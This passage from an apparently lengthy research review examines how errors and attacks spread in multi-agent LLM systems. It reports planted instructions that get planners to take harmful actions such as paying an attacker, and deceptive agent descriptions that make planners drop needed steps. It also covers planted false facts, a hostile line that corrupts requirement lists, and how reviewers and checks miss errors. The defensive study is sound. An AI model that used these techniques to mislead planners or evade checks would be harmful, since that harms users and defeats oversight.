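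GPT-5-mini did the planning and GPT-5-nano the execution, so the GPT figures combine the effect of the role with the effect of the model. Part of the 21-point gap may exist because GPT-5-mini carries out planted instructions more readily. The other system gives a cleaner comparison because Gemini 2.5 Flash filled both roles. Its planner was clearly more vulnerable than its executor only for leaks. The table also does not establish which model family is safer, because Dong and colleagues worded the planted content differently for each.

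Content in the executor's report also reaches the planner, but later. In the GPT system, attacks through this report succeeded more often than attacks through the message to the executor, as one would expect if the planner is the weak point. In the Gemini system, they succeeded less often.

### Whether the error spreads through the division of the task

Dong and colleagues suggest that a manipulated planner does more damage than a manipulated executor because it divides the task wrongly and the error spreads to later steps, while an executor typically spoils only its own subtasks. Their measurements do not test this explanation, because an attack counts as successful if the harmful action took place, even if the planner divided the user's task correctly and added that action as an extra step at the end.

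Content that enters earlier also has more chances to take effect. In the GPT system, content in the message to the executor succeeded 60.6% of the time. Suppose the planner reads the planted content twice, once at the start and once when it plans again, and each reading independently has the same 60.6% chance of leading to the harmful action. The action then takes place with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.606)^2 \approx 0.84.$$

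This is close to the 82% that Dong and colleagues measured, although the calculation involves no wrong division of the task.

The number of agents that read an error also matters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow that answered questions using several documents. When the error was in input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in only one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. An error in a planner's input can likewise affect both the planner and, through the plan, the executor.

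A better test plants the same content both when the plan is fixed and when the planner can change it. *FlowSteer* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system in which the planner chooses the subtasks, the agent for each one and which agents read each other's work. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and 108 analytical tasks, with six versions of a misleading argument added to the user's request. In one condition, the agents kept the workflow the planner had designed for the original request. In the other, the planner designed a new workflow from the manipulated request. A judge model decided whether the final answer supported the false conclusion.

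Averaged over the six versions, the answer supported the false conclusion in 36% of runs with the original workflow and 38% with the one the planner redesigned, so the redesign added very little. But even with the original workflow, the agents worked on the manipulated request, and the misleading argument could influence them directly. A false claim can therefore spread without a bad division of the task, though a bad division may still do harm.

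Redesigning the workflow also changed which arguments worked best. With the original workflow, an argument tailored to the most influential subtask succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 17% for one tailored to the least influential. With a new workflow, the figures were 21% and 25%.

In a further test, Li and colleagues added guidance meant to steer which agents read each other's work. This raised success from 57% to 66% with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 66% to 64% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, randomly chosen guidance worked better than the guidance they had designed. The structure of the workflow evidently has some influence, but its effect does not carry over from model to model.

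To show the effect of a bad plan alone, an experimenter has to plant content where only the planner will read it, such as in the descriptions it uses to choose among its agents.

### Misleading descriptions of agents

A planner usually learns what each agent can do from a short written description. When developers add an agent made by another company, that company writes the description. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one such description can do.

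The system had a planner and seven agents, which handled databases, web searches, documents, media, Python code, terminal commands and general reasoning. The experiment used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require several of these abilities, and altered only the database agent's description. The new description was still accurate about the database agent, but it added content about how to plan or what the other agents were good for. Some of this content gave the planner false information about the other agents.

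The agents themselves were unchanged and carried out the subtasks they received. Only the planner read the descriptions, so any change in the results had to come through the plan. The table shows the eight manipulations and their effects with DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role.

| Intended change to the plan | Measured change to the plan | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84% | 15 min |
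| Split work needlessly | Subtasks per task rose from 2.0 to 6.3 | 69% | 32 min |
| Merge separate work | Subtasks per task fell from 2.0 to 1.0 | 73% | 11 min |
| Add needless checks | Share of subtasks that only check others rose from 5% to 49% | 57% | 29 min |
| Overload the terminal agent | Its share of plans rose from 2% to 13%, and 57% of its subtasks did not suit it | 73% | 14 min |
| Leave out the web agent | Its share of plans fell from 60% to 4% | 37% | 9 min |
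| Demand excessive work | Share of subtasks with needless demands rose from 40% to 54% | 67% | 21 min |
| Omit intermediate results | Share of needed results that the plan did not request rose from 20% to 56% | 73% | 15 min |
| Settle on an assumption too early | Share of subtasks that did so rose from 10% to 19% | 75% | 15 min |

Leaving out the web agent did the most damage. One task was to find how many more layers one language model had than another. Normally, the planner had the web agent find both numbers and the reasoning agent subtract them. After the manipulation, the planner asked the reasoning agent to supply the numbers as well. Across all tasks, the system used 87% fewer tokens because it skipped most of the research, so a developer who watched only costs might have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

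Needless splitting doubled the running time but hardly changed the number of tokens, because the same work passed through a longer chain of agents. Needless checking more than doubled the number of tokens, yet the system solved far fewer tasks.

The manipulation that made the planner settle on assumptions too early most closely resembles the refund run. The planner wrote an interpretation into the subtasks before any agent had gathered evidence, and the agents then worked from it. The success rate fell by 10 percentage points, one of the smaller drops in the table.

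The success rates match counts out of 51 tasks, so the smaller drops are only five or six tasks and could partly be chance. The drop from 43 solved tasks to 19 without the web agent is far too large to be explained by chance. A language model judged most of the changes to the plans, although three other judge models found changes in the same direction.

Yu and colleagues repeated three of the manipulations (splitting, leaving out the web agent and demanding excessive work) with six planner models, and all six changed their plans in the intended direction. In OWL, another multi-agent system, leaving out the web agent lowered success from 69% to 46%, and each of the other two manipulations lowered it to about 61%.

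These results support part of Dong and colleagues' explanation by showing that a planner's mistake in dividing or assigning work can spoil the result even when every other agent does its job. They do not show that such mistakes caused the gap between planner and executor in *PEAR*. The altered agent is also hard to identify afterwards. In the example about the two language models, the database agent did not appear in any of the three altered plans, so monitoring its behaviour would have revealed nothing.

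#### A defence that filters descriptions

Yu and colleagues propose a defence called DescGuard, which rewrites an agent's description before the planner sees it. A simple program removes hidden characters and leftover markup. A language model then tones down emphasis and keeps only the agent's function, required input, output and limits on use. Finally, the model restates this information so that it concerns only that agent. A separate model checks each stage and sends back work that fails.

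The defence does not try to detect malicious text, because ordinary descriptions often resemble it. In a sample of 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces, between 23% and 36% of each marketplace's descriptions contained material outside the four categories.

| Manipulation | Tasks solved without DescGuard | Tasks solved with DescGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 82% |
| Split work needlessly | 69% | 86% |
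| Leave out the web agent | 37% | 84% |
| Demand excessive work | 67% | 82% |

DescGuard restored success to about its normal level in all three cases. When nobody had tampered with the description, it reduced the number of successful tasks by at most one out of 51. The plans also returned nearly to normal, except that 48% of subtasks still contained needless demands after the third manipulation, compared with 40% normally. Yu and colleagues did not report results for the other five manipulations. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked could write a description to get past it.

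DescGuard doesn't check whether an agent's description of itself is true. If a company falsely described its retriever as returning only orders that qualify for a refund, the filter would probably keep the claim as an ordinary statement of what the agent does. The planner might then leave out the step that opens the refund policy.

### Planted instructions and planted beliefs

Dong and colleagues planted instructions to take an action the attacker wants, such as paying money into the attacker's account. A planted belief, by contrast, is a false statement the attacker wants the agents to rely on, such as a forged 90-day refund limit.

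*PEAR* measures whether the system carried out an instruction, so its results are little evidence of whether the system would accept a false fact. The same GPT pair carried out 85% of the harmful actions when the user simply requested them and 82% after manipulation of the planner's input, so the second figure mainly shows that these models do what they are told. Dong and colleagues also report that pairs which completed more ordinary tasks carried out more harmful ones, perhaps because they follow all instructions better. But they compared only three pairs in each of two families, and most of the differences were small.

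A planted belief could in principle be more effective than a planted instruction, because it may not look harmful. For example, a model may refuse to send money to a stranger but accept a wrong refund period. A planted belief could also be less effective, because a model can check it against other evidence. It cannot check an instruction this way, since an instruction is neither true nor false.

Li and colleagues compared the two more directly by adding either a misleading argument or the attacker's goal itself to the user's request. Averaged over four model families, attacks on the analytical tasks succeeded in 17% of runs with the argument and 41% with the stated goal. On open-ended professional tasks, the figures were 8% and 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a stated goal as a preference of the user, especially when a task has no single right answer. Part of the difference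 may therefore come from agents reasonably obeying what looked like the user's own request.

How a false claim is presented can reverse this order. With GPT-4o-mini on the analytical tasks, the plain argument succeeded 30% of the time, the stated goal 35%, and a more persuasive argument tailored to an important subtask 57%. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding about official-sounding messages.

Stronger executors helped more than a stronger planner against Li and colleagues' full attack, which combined a persuasive argument with guidance about the workflow. On the analytical tasks, the attack succeeded an average of 59% of the time when one model filled all the roles, 62% with a stronger planner, and 47% with stronger executors. On the open-ended tasks, stronger executors lowered the attack's success rate in three model families but raised it from 54% to 66% in the DeepSeek family.

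In *PEAR*, by contrast, the planner's quality mattered more, but that experiment measured success on ordinary tasks and required the executor to follow the plan exactly. Li and colleagues' executors exchanged messages for three rounds before the system combined their work, so they had more chances to reject a false claim. A developer may therefore need a good planner to complete ordinary tasks and good executors to resist a manipulated planner.

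Measuring a planted belief requires a rule for when an agent has adopted it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives a false fact to one agent and has a judge model read another agent's response. The response counts as adoption if it uses the fact as a premise, for example by building a plan around it or accepting it for one part of a system. Merely reporting the fact doesn't count, which avoids the error that Rodrigues found. The judge is given only the false fact and a single response, so it could still miss cases where the fact influences an agent that doesn't mention it.

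The most direct experiment would put a false fact into an otherwise sound plan. *Alpha* (2026) did something similar by corrupting the planner's output in robot manipulation tasks. The agent that used a language model failed all 15 of these trials, and no later stage of the system made up for the corrupted plan. A scripted controller succeeded in all 15 matching trials. In the other 60 pairs of trials, which included disturbances to the robot's movements and perception, the agent and the controller did equally well.

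However, corruption covers more than believable false facts, and a robot controller has less opportunity to look up the truth than an executor with search tools. None of these experiments put a believable false fact into an otherwise correct plan and varied whether the executor could check it.

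## Experiments on reviewers and on where a check is placed

A reviewer that sees only the finished text can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. Suppose the refund workflow ends with this report: "We refunded 300 orders at $50 each, $15,000 in total. All were under 90 days old, as the refund policy requires." The reviewer can check the multiplication and would notice if the executor had written $12,000. But a shop that really had a 90-day policy would produce the same report, so the reviewer cannot tell from the text that this shop's policy is different.

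A model that questioned the 90 days because 30 is more common would also question the correct report from the shop that does allow 90, so it has to open the policy to tell the two reports apart. The value of a check therefore depends on when it runs, what the reviewer can compare the text with, and what happens after it finds a fault.

### How a wrong figure becomes an approved conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar measured how hard a false figure is to find as it passes through four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings.

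The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings with known numerical answers. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures in its output, for a total of 346 altered figures. The program raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar give the example of Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. The altered text says $71.2 billion. From this the analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, and the writer reports the rise and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer then approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned. On the example's own numbers, costs in the previous year were about $65.7 billion, so they had really fallen by about 4%, and the writer has explained a rise that did not happen. (The alteration is only 12.8%, below the stated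 minimum of 15%, so the example may be an illustration instead of one of the 346 cases.)

Anyone with the filing can check the $71.2 billion directly. Checking the 8.3% requires figures from two years and a calculation, and rejecting the supply-chain explanation requires first finding out that costs did not rise.

Singh and Pawar looked for the errors in two ways after each stage. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without any sources, flagged suspicious claims. A program compared the numbers with the correct answers, passages from the filings and the researcher's output from before the alteration.

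| Text examined | Found by the GPT-4o judge | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came at the stage where the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer's stage made little difference. These percentages are based on all 346 errors, including any that later agents left out of their text, so they probably overstate how much harder the remaining errors were to find.

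The judge could find errors without sources because some altered figures were implausible. When four other models examined the researcher's text, they found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which were more often believable. A 90-day refund period is also believable. Overall detection ranged from 51.4% of errors for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates for these judges, so a high score could partly reflect a tendency to flag everything.

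### Handoff checks compared with an end check

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the four agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements. The first had no check. The second had an end check, in which a program looked for wrong numbers. The third had handoff checks, which ran the same kind of program after the researcher, the analyst and the writer. When a handoff check found a wrong number, it attached an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected one.

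| | No check | End check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Handoff checks raised the number of error-free reports from 26 to 96 out of 140. The end check ran after the last agent and could not change the report, so its small advantage over no check can only be variation between runs.

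The same reasoning applies to quality. Reports with handoff checks scored 0.51 points lower than reports with an end check and 0.23 points lower than reports with no check. Since the end check didn't alter any text, the average of the end-check and no-check scores, 4.30, is a better baseline. Measured against it, handoff checks lowered quality by about 0.37 points.

Some of that drop in the quality score comes from gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases that the handoff checks flagged, a later agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. The score measured internal consistency without checking the filings, so it penalised a missing figure but not a false one. Only 1 of the 266 flags fell on a correct value, so mistaken corrections did not cause the drop.

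### Whether timing matters more than method

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. But their handoff and end checks differed in more than timing, because only the handoff checks could lead to a correction. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for repair.

A rough calculation suggests that an end check might leave about 20% of the errors, close to the 16.2% left with handoff checks. Without checks, 60.7% survive. The calculation assumes that an end check would find 67.1% of these, the share the program found in the last agent's text in the detection experiment, and that the agents would remove everything it found. The estimate is loose because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that much of the measured advantage of handoff checks came from being able to correct errors at all.

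Both kinds of check also relied on reference data that a deployed system may lack. In the detection experiment, the references included the researcher's text from before the alteration, and the handoff checks seem to have used the same references. When the researcher itself misreads a filing, no correct earlier version exists. A deployed check would have to find the right passage in the filing and could pick the wrong one.

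#### What the later checks had left to find

The three handoff checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of all 346 errors. Singh and Pawar take the decline as evidence that an error is almost impossible to catch once a writer has put it into prose. But many of the 346 errors were no longer in the text when the later checks ran. The last column below corrects for this, assuming that every flagged error was still in the text.

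| Output checked | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged, out of all 346 | Errors flagged, out of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst's | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer's | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Prose made errors harder to catch, but the check on the writer's text still flagged about four in ten of the errors it could have found.

The table also casts doubt on the advice to put the most resources into the first check. Singh and Pawar consider the checks on the analyst and the writer less valuable because they flagged almost nothing that the first had missed. But the first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, and 70.2% were still in the analyst's text afterwards. The large drop came after the second check, which flagged many of the same errors. The agents may have acted on the correction because it was repeated, which a run with only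 the first check would test.

#### Late checks that can act on what they find

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested end-of-run checks that could change the outcome. An orchestrator read the user's request and listed its requirements, two workers proposed settings, and a merger combined them into a decision. If the checker found a broken requirement, the merger had one chance to repair the decision. If the decision still failed the check, the system stopped without acting. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B on 48 invented office tasks without an attack.

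| Check on the final decision | Acted correctly | Acted and broke a requirement | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Language model | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| Program using the orchestrator's list | 44% | 15% | 40% |
| Program using a correct list | 60% | 0% | 40% |

A late check therefore greatly reduced harmful decisions, mostly by stopping runs. Stopping a run is useful before a payment, but someone still has to finish the task.

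Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of checker at the same moment. While the program made the decisions, a language model judged the same outputs with the same information, but its verdicts were not acted on. Among 61 faulty decisions made under attack, the program flagged 78.7% and the language model 59.0%. On 28 sound decisions made without an attack, the language model's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the program's. Since the timing was identical, these differences came from the method of checking. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, produced only four faulty decisions, too few to confirm the result. The program works only when someone can write each requirement as a condition on numbers, such as "order age at most 30 days".

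*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of coding agents, using seven coding models and two sets of programming tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the range of average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for each group of designs.

| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
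| Instructions at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The same agent rechecks at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic reviews at the end | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The latest check in the workflow worked best on average when a separate model, the critic, carried it out. The critic started with an empty context, read the original task and could run its own tests on the agent's files. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date in an unexpected position and reported that the pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the fault. Critics added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench, whereas designs that rejected the agent's work and made it recheck itself added 60% to 76%.

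Timing still mattered, because repairs take time. On SWE-bench Verified, asking an agent to recheck its own work raised accuracy by 4.1 points when the request came early enough for repairs, but had no benefit at the very end (−0.3 points). In another task, a critic confirmed a real fault, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed it.

These designs differ in who does the checking as well as when, so they do not isolate the effect of timing either. A late critic also suits programming because it can test the finished program. The equivalent in the refund run would be a reviewer that opens the policy after the executor has prepared the payments but before it sends them.

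### Errors that pass every check

Singh and Pawar predict how many errors get through a chain of checks with the same kind of product as the earlier survival formula. They multiply the escape probabilities $s_k$, each of which is one minus the share of errors that check $k$ flags:

$$P(\text{escape all three}) = s_1 s_2 s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

The predicted share of errors that pass all three checks is 10.6%. In the experiment, at least one check flagged 76.9% of errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the predicted share.

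The paper compares the 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report and attributes the gap to checks that failed to recognise reformatted numbers. But escaping the checks is different from surviving in the report. An error can escape every check and still not reach the report because the writer leaves the figure out, or it can survive after a check flags it because the next agent keeps it.

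The prediction is too low because the formula treats the checks as independent. The first check missed 85 errors. If the later checks had caught their usual shares of these, they would have found about 48, but they found only 5. The second check flagged 179 errors in total, at least 174 of which the first had already flagged.

The correct calculation uses the chance that an error escapes the later checks given that it has escaped the first, which was 80 out of 85, or 94%:

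$$0.246 \times 0.94 \approx 0.231.$$

An error that one check misses is likely to pass the next because all three checks use the same program and similar reference data. For example, if the program fails to match "71200" in a table that reports millions of dollars with "$71.2 billion" in the text, it may fail the same way at every handoff.

Zhang and colleagues found diminishing returns from extra reviews by model critics as well. With one review, the agents solved 62.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. A second round of review raised this to 65.6%, and two more rounds raised it only to 66.1%. With four separate critics and a single round of repairs, the agents solved 65.8%.

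### Reviewers that share the worker's errors

A reviewer may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match one third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

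Suppose a worker answers 1,000 questions wrongly. A reviewer answers the same questions and approves the worker's answer when the two match. If the reviewer gets 400 wrong, the Helm figure implies that it approves 240 wrong answers. If it picked its wrong answers at random, it would approve about 133.

Using another company's model as the reviewer helps less than one might expect. On HELM, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. A plausible false statement in a plan could likewise mislead both the planner and the reviewer.

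Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as right when it shared them. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong. A cheaper model reviewing a stronger model's plans may therefore reject good ones, unless it can look things up.

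#### Whether a different model finds different errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested combinations of reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Each contained five planted errors, and the reviewers saw only the text.

In one review each, the model that had written the material found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%) and missed 65. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7%, so adding a different model found more errors than repeating the review. However, the two models' findings overlapped more than chance would predict. If their findings had been independent, they would have had only about 24 errors in common and would have found about 96 between them.

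The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company, did no better alone than the original model reviewing in a fresh session.

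The data have serious weaknesses. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Song could not verify the original model's reviews against raw outputs and excluded one run of doubtful origin. The 56.7% is also the best result among the mixed pairings, the lowest of which was 44.7%. Even so, no pairing found more than 57% of the errors, so approval by two different models is far from proof that a text is correct.

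#### Agreement and missing premises

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether their output had it. They also measured how often each model reproduced mistakes that doctors identified in realistic medical cases. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of these mistakes. This is a correlation across ten models, but it is a reason not to treat a planner's approval of its own plan as evidence that the plan is right.

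Reviewers also have trouble noticing what is absent. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checking chains of reasoning were worse at detecting missing premises than contradictions or invented facts. In the refund run, the plan lacks a step that opens the policy, so it contains nothing for a reviewer to object to. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of two models reviewing research manuscripts, concludes that such models may be useful for drafting comments under human oversight but are not suitable for screening manuscripts or checking figures.

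### An audit that detects problems without fixing them

A check can also find a problem without being able to fix it. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested a three-stage workflow on 60 cases derived from consumer complaints about financial companies. A decision stage made a recommendation, an audit stage looked for problems with the evidence, and an escalation stage tried to recover from them. Rahman ran every case with clean evidence and with three damaged versions: a summary that lost details, one with missing items, and one with conflicting information. The model was GLM-5.2 throughout.

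On the damaged cases, all 141 readable audit outputs reported damaged evidence, and 6 of them also carried a marker for false assurance. The escalation stage recovered in none of its 112 readable outputs.

The experiment's design makes the contrast less striking. The audit results cover only damaged cases, so a model that always reported a problem would also have scored 100%. Rahman took every measure from fields the model filled in about its own work, with no independent judge. An output counted as recovered only if the model marked its judgment valid, so a model that correctly refused to decide because evidence was missing counted as a failure. The experiment also did not test whether fetching more evidence would have helped. If a summary has lost the refund date, an escalation agent that reads the same summary cannot restore it, so stopping is the right response.

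The baseline was also weak. Only about half of the decision outputs followed the required format when the evidence was clean. With summarised evidence, 85% did, although none counted as successful. A format-only check would therefore have recorded an improvement when the evidence got worse. The experiment ran one model once, so it cannot show how often real systems fail to recover, but it shows why detection and recovery need to be measured separately.

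### Checking the plan itself

Singh and Pawar's survival rates for errors in financial reports do not transfer to planner errors, because their workflow had no planner and they planted their errors after the first worker had finished. An error in a plan can also leave every later number correct. In the refund run, the retriever returns 300 real orders with accurate dates and prices. A program that compared each figure with the shop's records would not detect that the retriever had selected the wrong orders.

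The reasoning about where an error is easiest to see does apply here. The planner's message contains the words "the refund period is 90 days", which a checker can compare with one line of the policy. After the retriever runs, the limit is visible only in the range of order dates. A check on the plan also comes before any payment, although the checker still has to read the policy.

Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence on this point, because their orchestrator was the only agent that read the user's request. About a fifth of its lists lacked the requirement the experiment was designed to test. When there was no attack, the program let harmful decisions through only when the list was wrong.

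They then added one hostile line that affected how the orchestrator extracted the requirements. Harmful decisions rose from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% with gemma-4-12b. In every one of these decisions, the orchestrator's list was wrong before any other agent received it. The list carried a digital signature to reveal later tampering, but the signature was valid because nobody had changed the list after the orchestrator wrote it. The program therefore checked the work against false criteria, as the reviewer did in the refund run.

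Chen and colleagues also designed a check that tests the list for completeness and signs of injected text before the other agents receive it. On the recorded runs, it blocked every harmful decision the hostile line had caused. This was close to a best case, because they had built the check's word lists from the same templates as the attacks. The check also blocked 46% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11% with gpt-oss-20b and 22% with gemma-4-12b. Many of these runs would have failed anyway, so the share of tasks completed correctly fell by only 8, 3 and 0 percentage points, respectively.

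## Comparisons of single agents and multi-agent architectures

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted errors in a workflow or weakened one of its agents. Other researchers compare whole multi-agent architectures with a single agent that does all the work. A single agent has no handoffs, so the comparison shows the overall effect of dividing the work, but not how much of that effect comes from errors that spread.

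### Five architectures on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent team. The current version covers 260 configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: financial analysis, web browsing, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The table shows the two benchmarks with the most extreme results.

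| Architecture | How the agents work | Financial tasks solved | Minecraft tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 35% | 57% |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs unchecked | 55% | 17% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate and vote | 61% | 33% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs workers, who also exchange messages | 60% | 35% |
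| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three workers and combines their results | 63% | 28% |

The centralised team solved 80.8% more financial tasks than the single agent, while the independent team solved 70% fewer Minecraft tasks. Differences were smaller on web browsing (−35% to +9%) and office tasks (−11% to +6%). Software repair and command-line work had only 20 tasks each, so their results have wide margins of error. With centralised coordination, GPT-5-nano's score on software repair rose from 5% to 35%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 70% to 55%.

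All the architectures had the same tools and prompts. Kim and colleagues also capped the number of iterations to try to equalise computation, but the centralised team still averaged 27.7 reasoning turns per task and the hybrid team 44.3, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing teams with single agents, classes the study's computation as only approximately matched. It credits a team's gain to coordination only if the single agent had at least as much computation, but it counts a loss against the team even if the single agent had less. By that rule, the losses in Minecraft are solid evidence against the teams, whereas the gains in financial analysis may partly come from extra computation.

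Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, and they call this their most robust finding. However, the coefficient that passed their stricter statistical tests shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent already does well. Whether extra agents help less on those tasks is measured by a different coefficient, which had a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounted for results being grouped by benchmark, so the 45% figure is a rough guide at best.

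### Tasks whose steps depend on one another

In PlanCraft, a Minecraft benchmark, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Financial questions are easier to divide because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs, and neither needs the other's result until the end.

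Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a mathematical treatment of agent architectures, writes the cost of dividing a sequential task as

$$C_{\text{team}} = k\,c_{\text{step}} + \sum_{j=1}^{h}\bigl(c_{\text{comm}} + c_{\text{recon},j}\bigr).$$

The task has $k$ steps, each using $c_{\text{step}}$ tokens, and $h$ handoffs. Handoff $j$ adds $c_{\text{comm}}$ tokens for writing and reading the message, plus $c_{\text{recon},j}$ for reconstructing what the message left out. A single agent uses only $k\,c_{\text{step}}$ tokens. In Banu's example, a coding agent fixes a bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. Splitting the job among three agents adds two handoffs of 45 tokens each, which raises the total from 300 to 390 tokens. The extra tokens are worthwhile only if one of the three agents contributes information or an ability that the single agent lacked.

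A handoff that loses information can also create a false premise about the state of the work. If one agent uses six blocks of diorite and the next plans from a summary written before that, the second agent's plan will rely on blocks that no longer exist. The PlanCraft example shows redundant work rather than this kind of mistake, so its poor results don't measure how far false premises spread.

### How the study computes error amplification

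Kim and colleagues also report an error amplification factor for each architecture. The table lists it alongside the share of tasks solved, averaged over the four benchmarks other than the software repair and command-line ones.

| Architecture | Amplification factor | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
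| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |

An earlier version of the paper, with the same factors, defined amplification as the team's failure probability divided by the single agent's:

$$A_e = \frac{E_{\text{MAS}}}{E_{\text{SAS}}}.$$

Here MAS stands for multi-agent system and SAS for single-agent system. The current version keeps this ratio as a task-level factor, with values of about 1.1 to 1.3. The numbers in the table are for a separate trace-level factor. Kim and colleagues say they estimated it by analyzing the tokens in execution traces, the records of each run, but they give no formula with that description, so it is unclear what is 17.2 times as numerous.

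The figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. Based on the success rates in the table, the independent team failed 63.0% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.2.

In a direct count of factual errors, independent agents made 4.6% more than the single agent, while the other three architectures made 22.7% fewer on average. The centralised team made fewer factual errors than the single agent despite having an amplification factor of 4.4. Kim and colleagues attribute the reduction to orchestrators and debating agents that checked the workers' outputs. The reduction was largest in financial analysis (31.4%), where the outputs were structured numbers that agents could verify.

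The trace-level factor also did not predict success in the study's own regression, which included other measures such as the number of messages and the overlap between agents' work ($p = 0.658$). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate reached $p = 0.022$, but was not significant after correction for testing 19 predictors. These results are only weak evidence that spreading errors are harmless, because each architecture has only one value of the factor, so the regression could hardly separate its effect from other differences between architectures.

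### What the factors imply about a false plan

The independent agents exchange no messages, so if one wrongly writes that the refund period is 90 days, the others cannot pick up the error from it. The 17.2 figure therefore does not measure one agent's reliance on another's false statement, whatever else it counts. If three agents each make their own mistake, errors accumulate without spreading from one agent to another.

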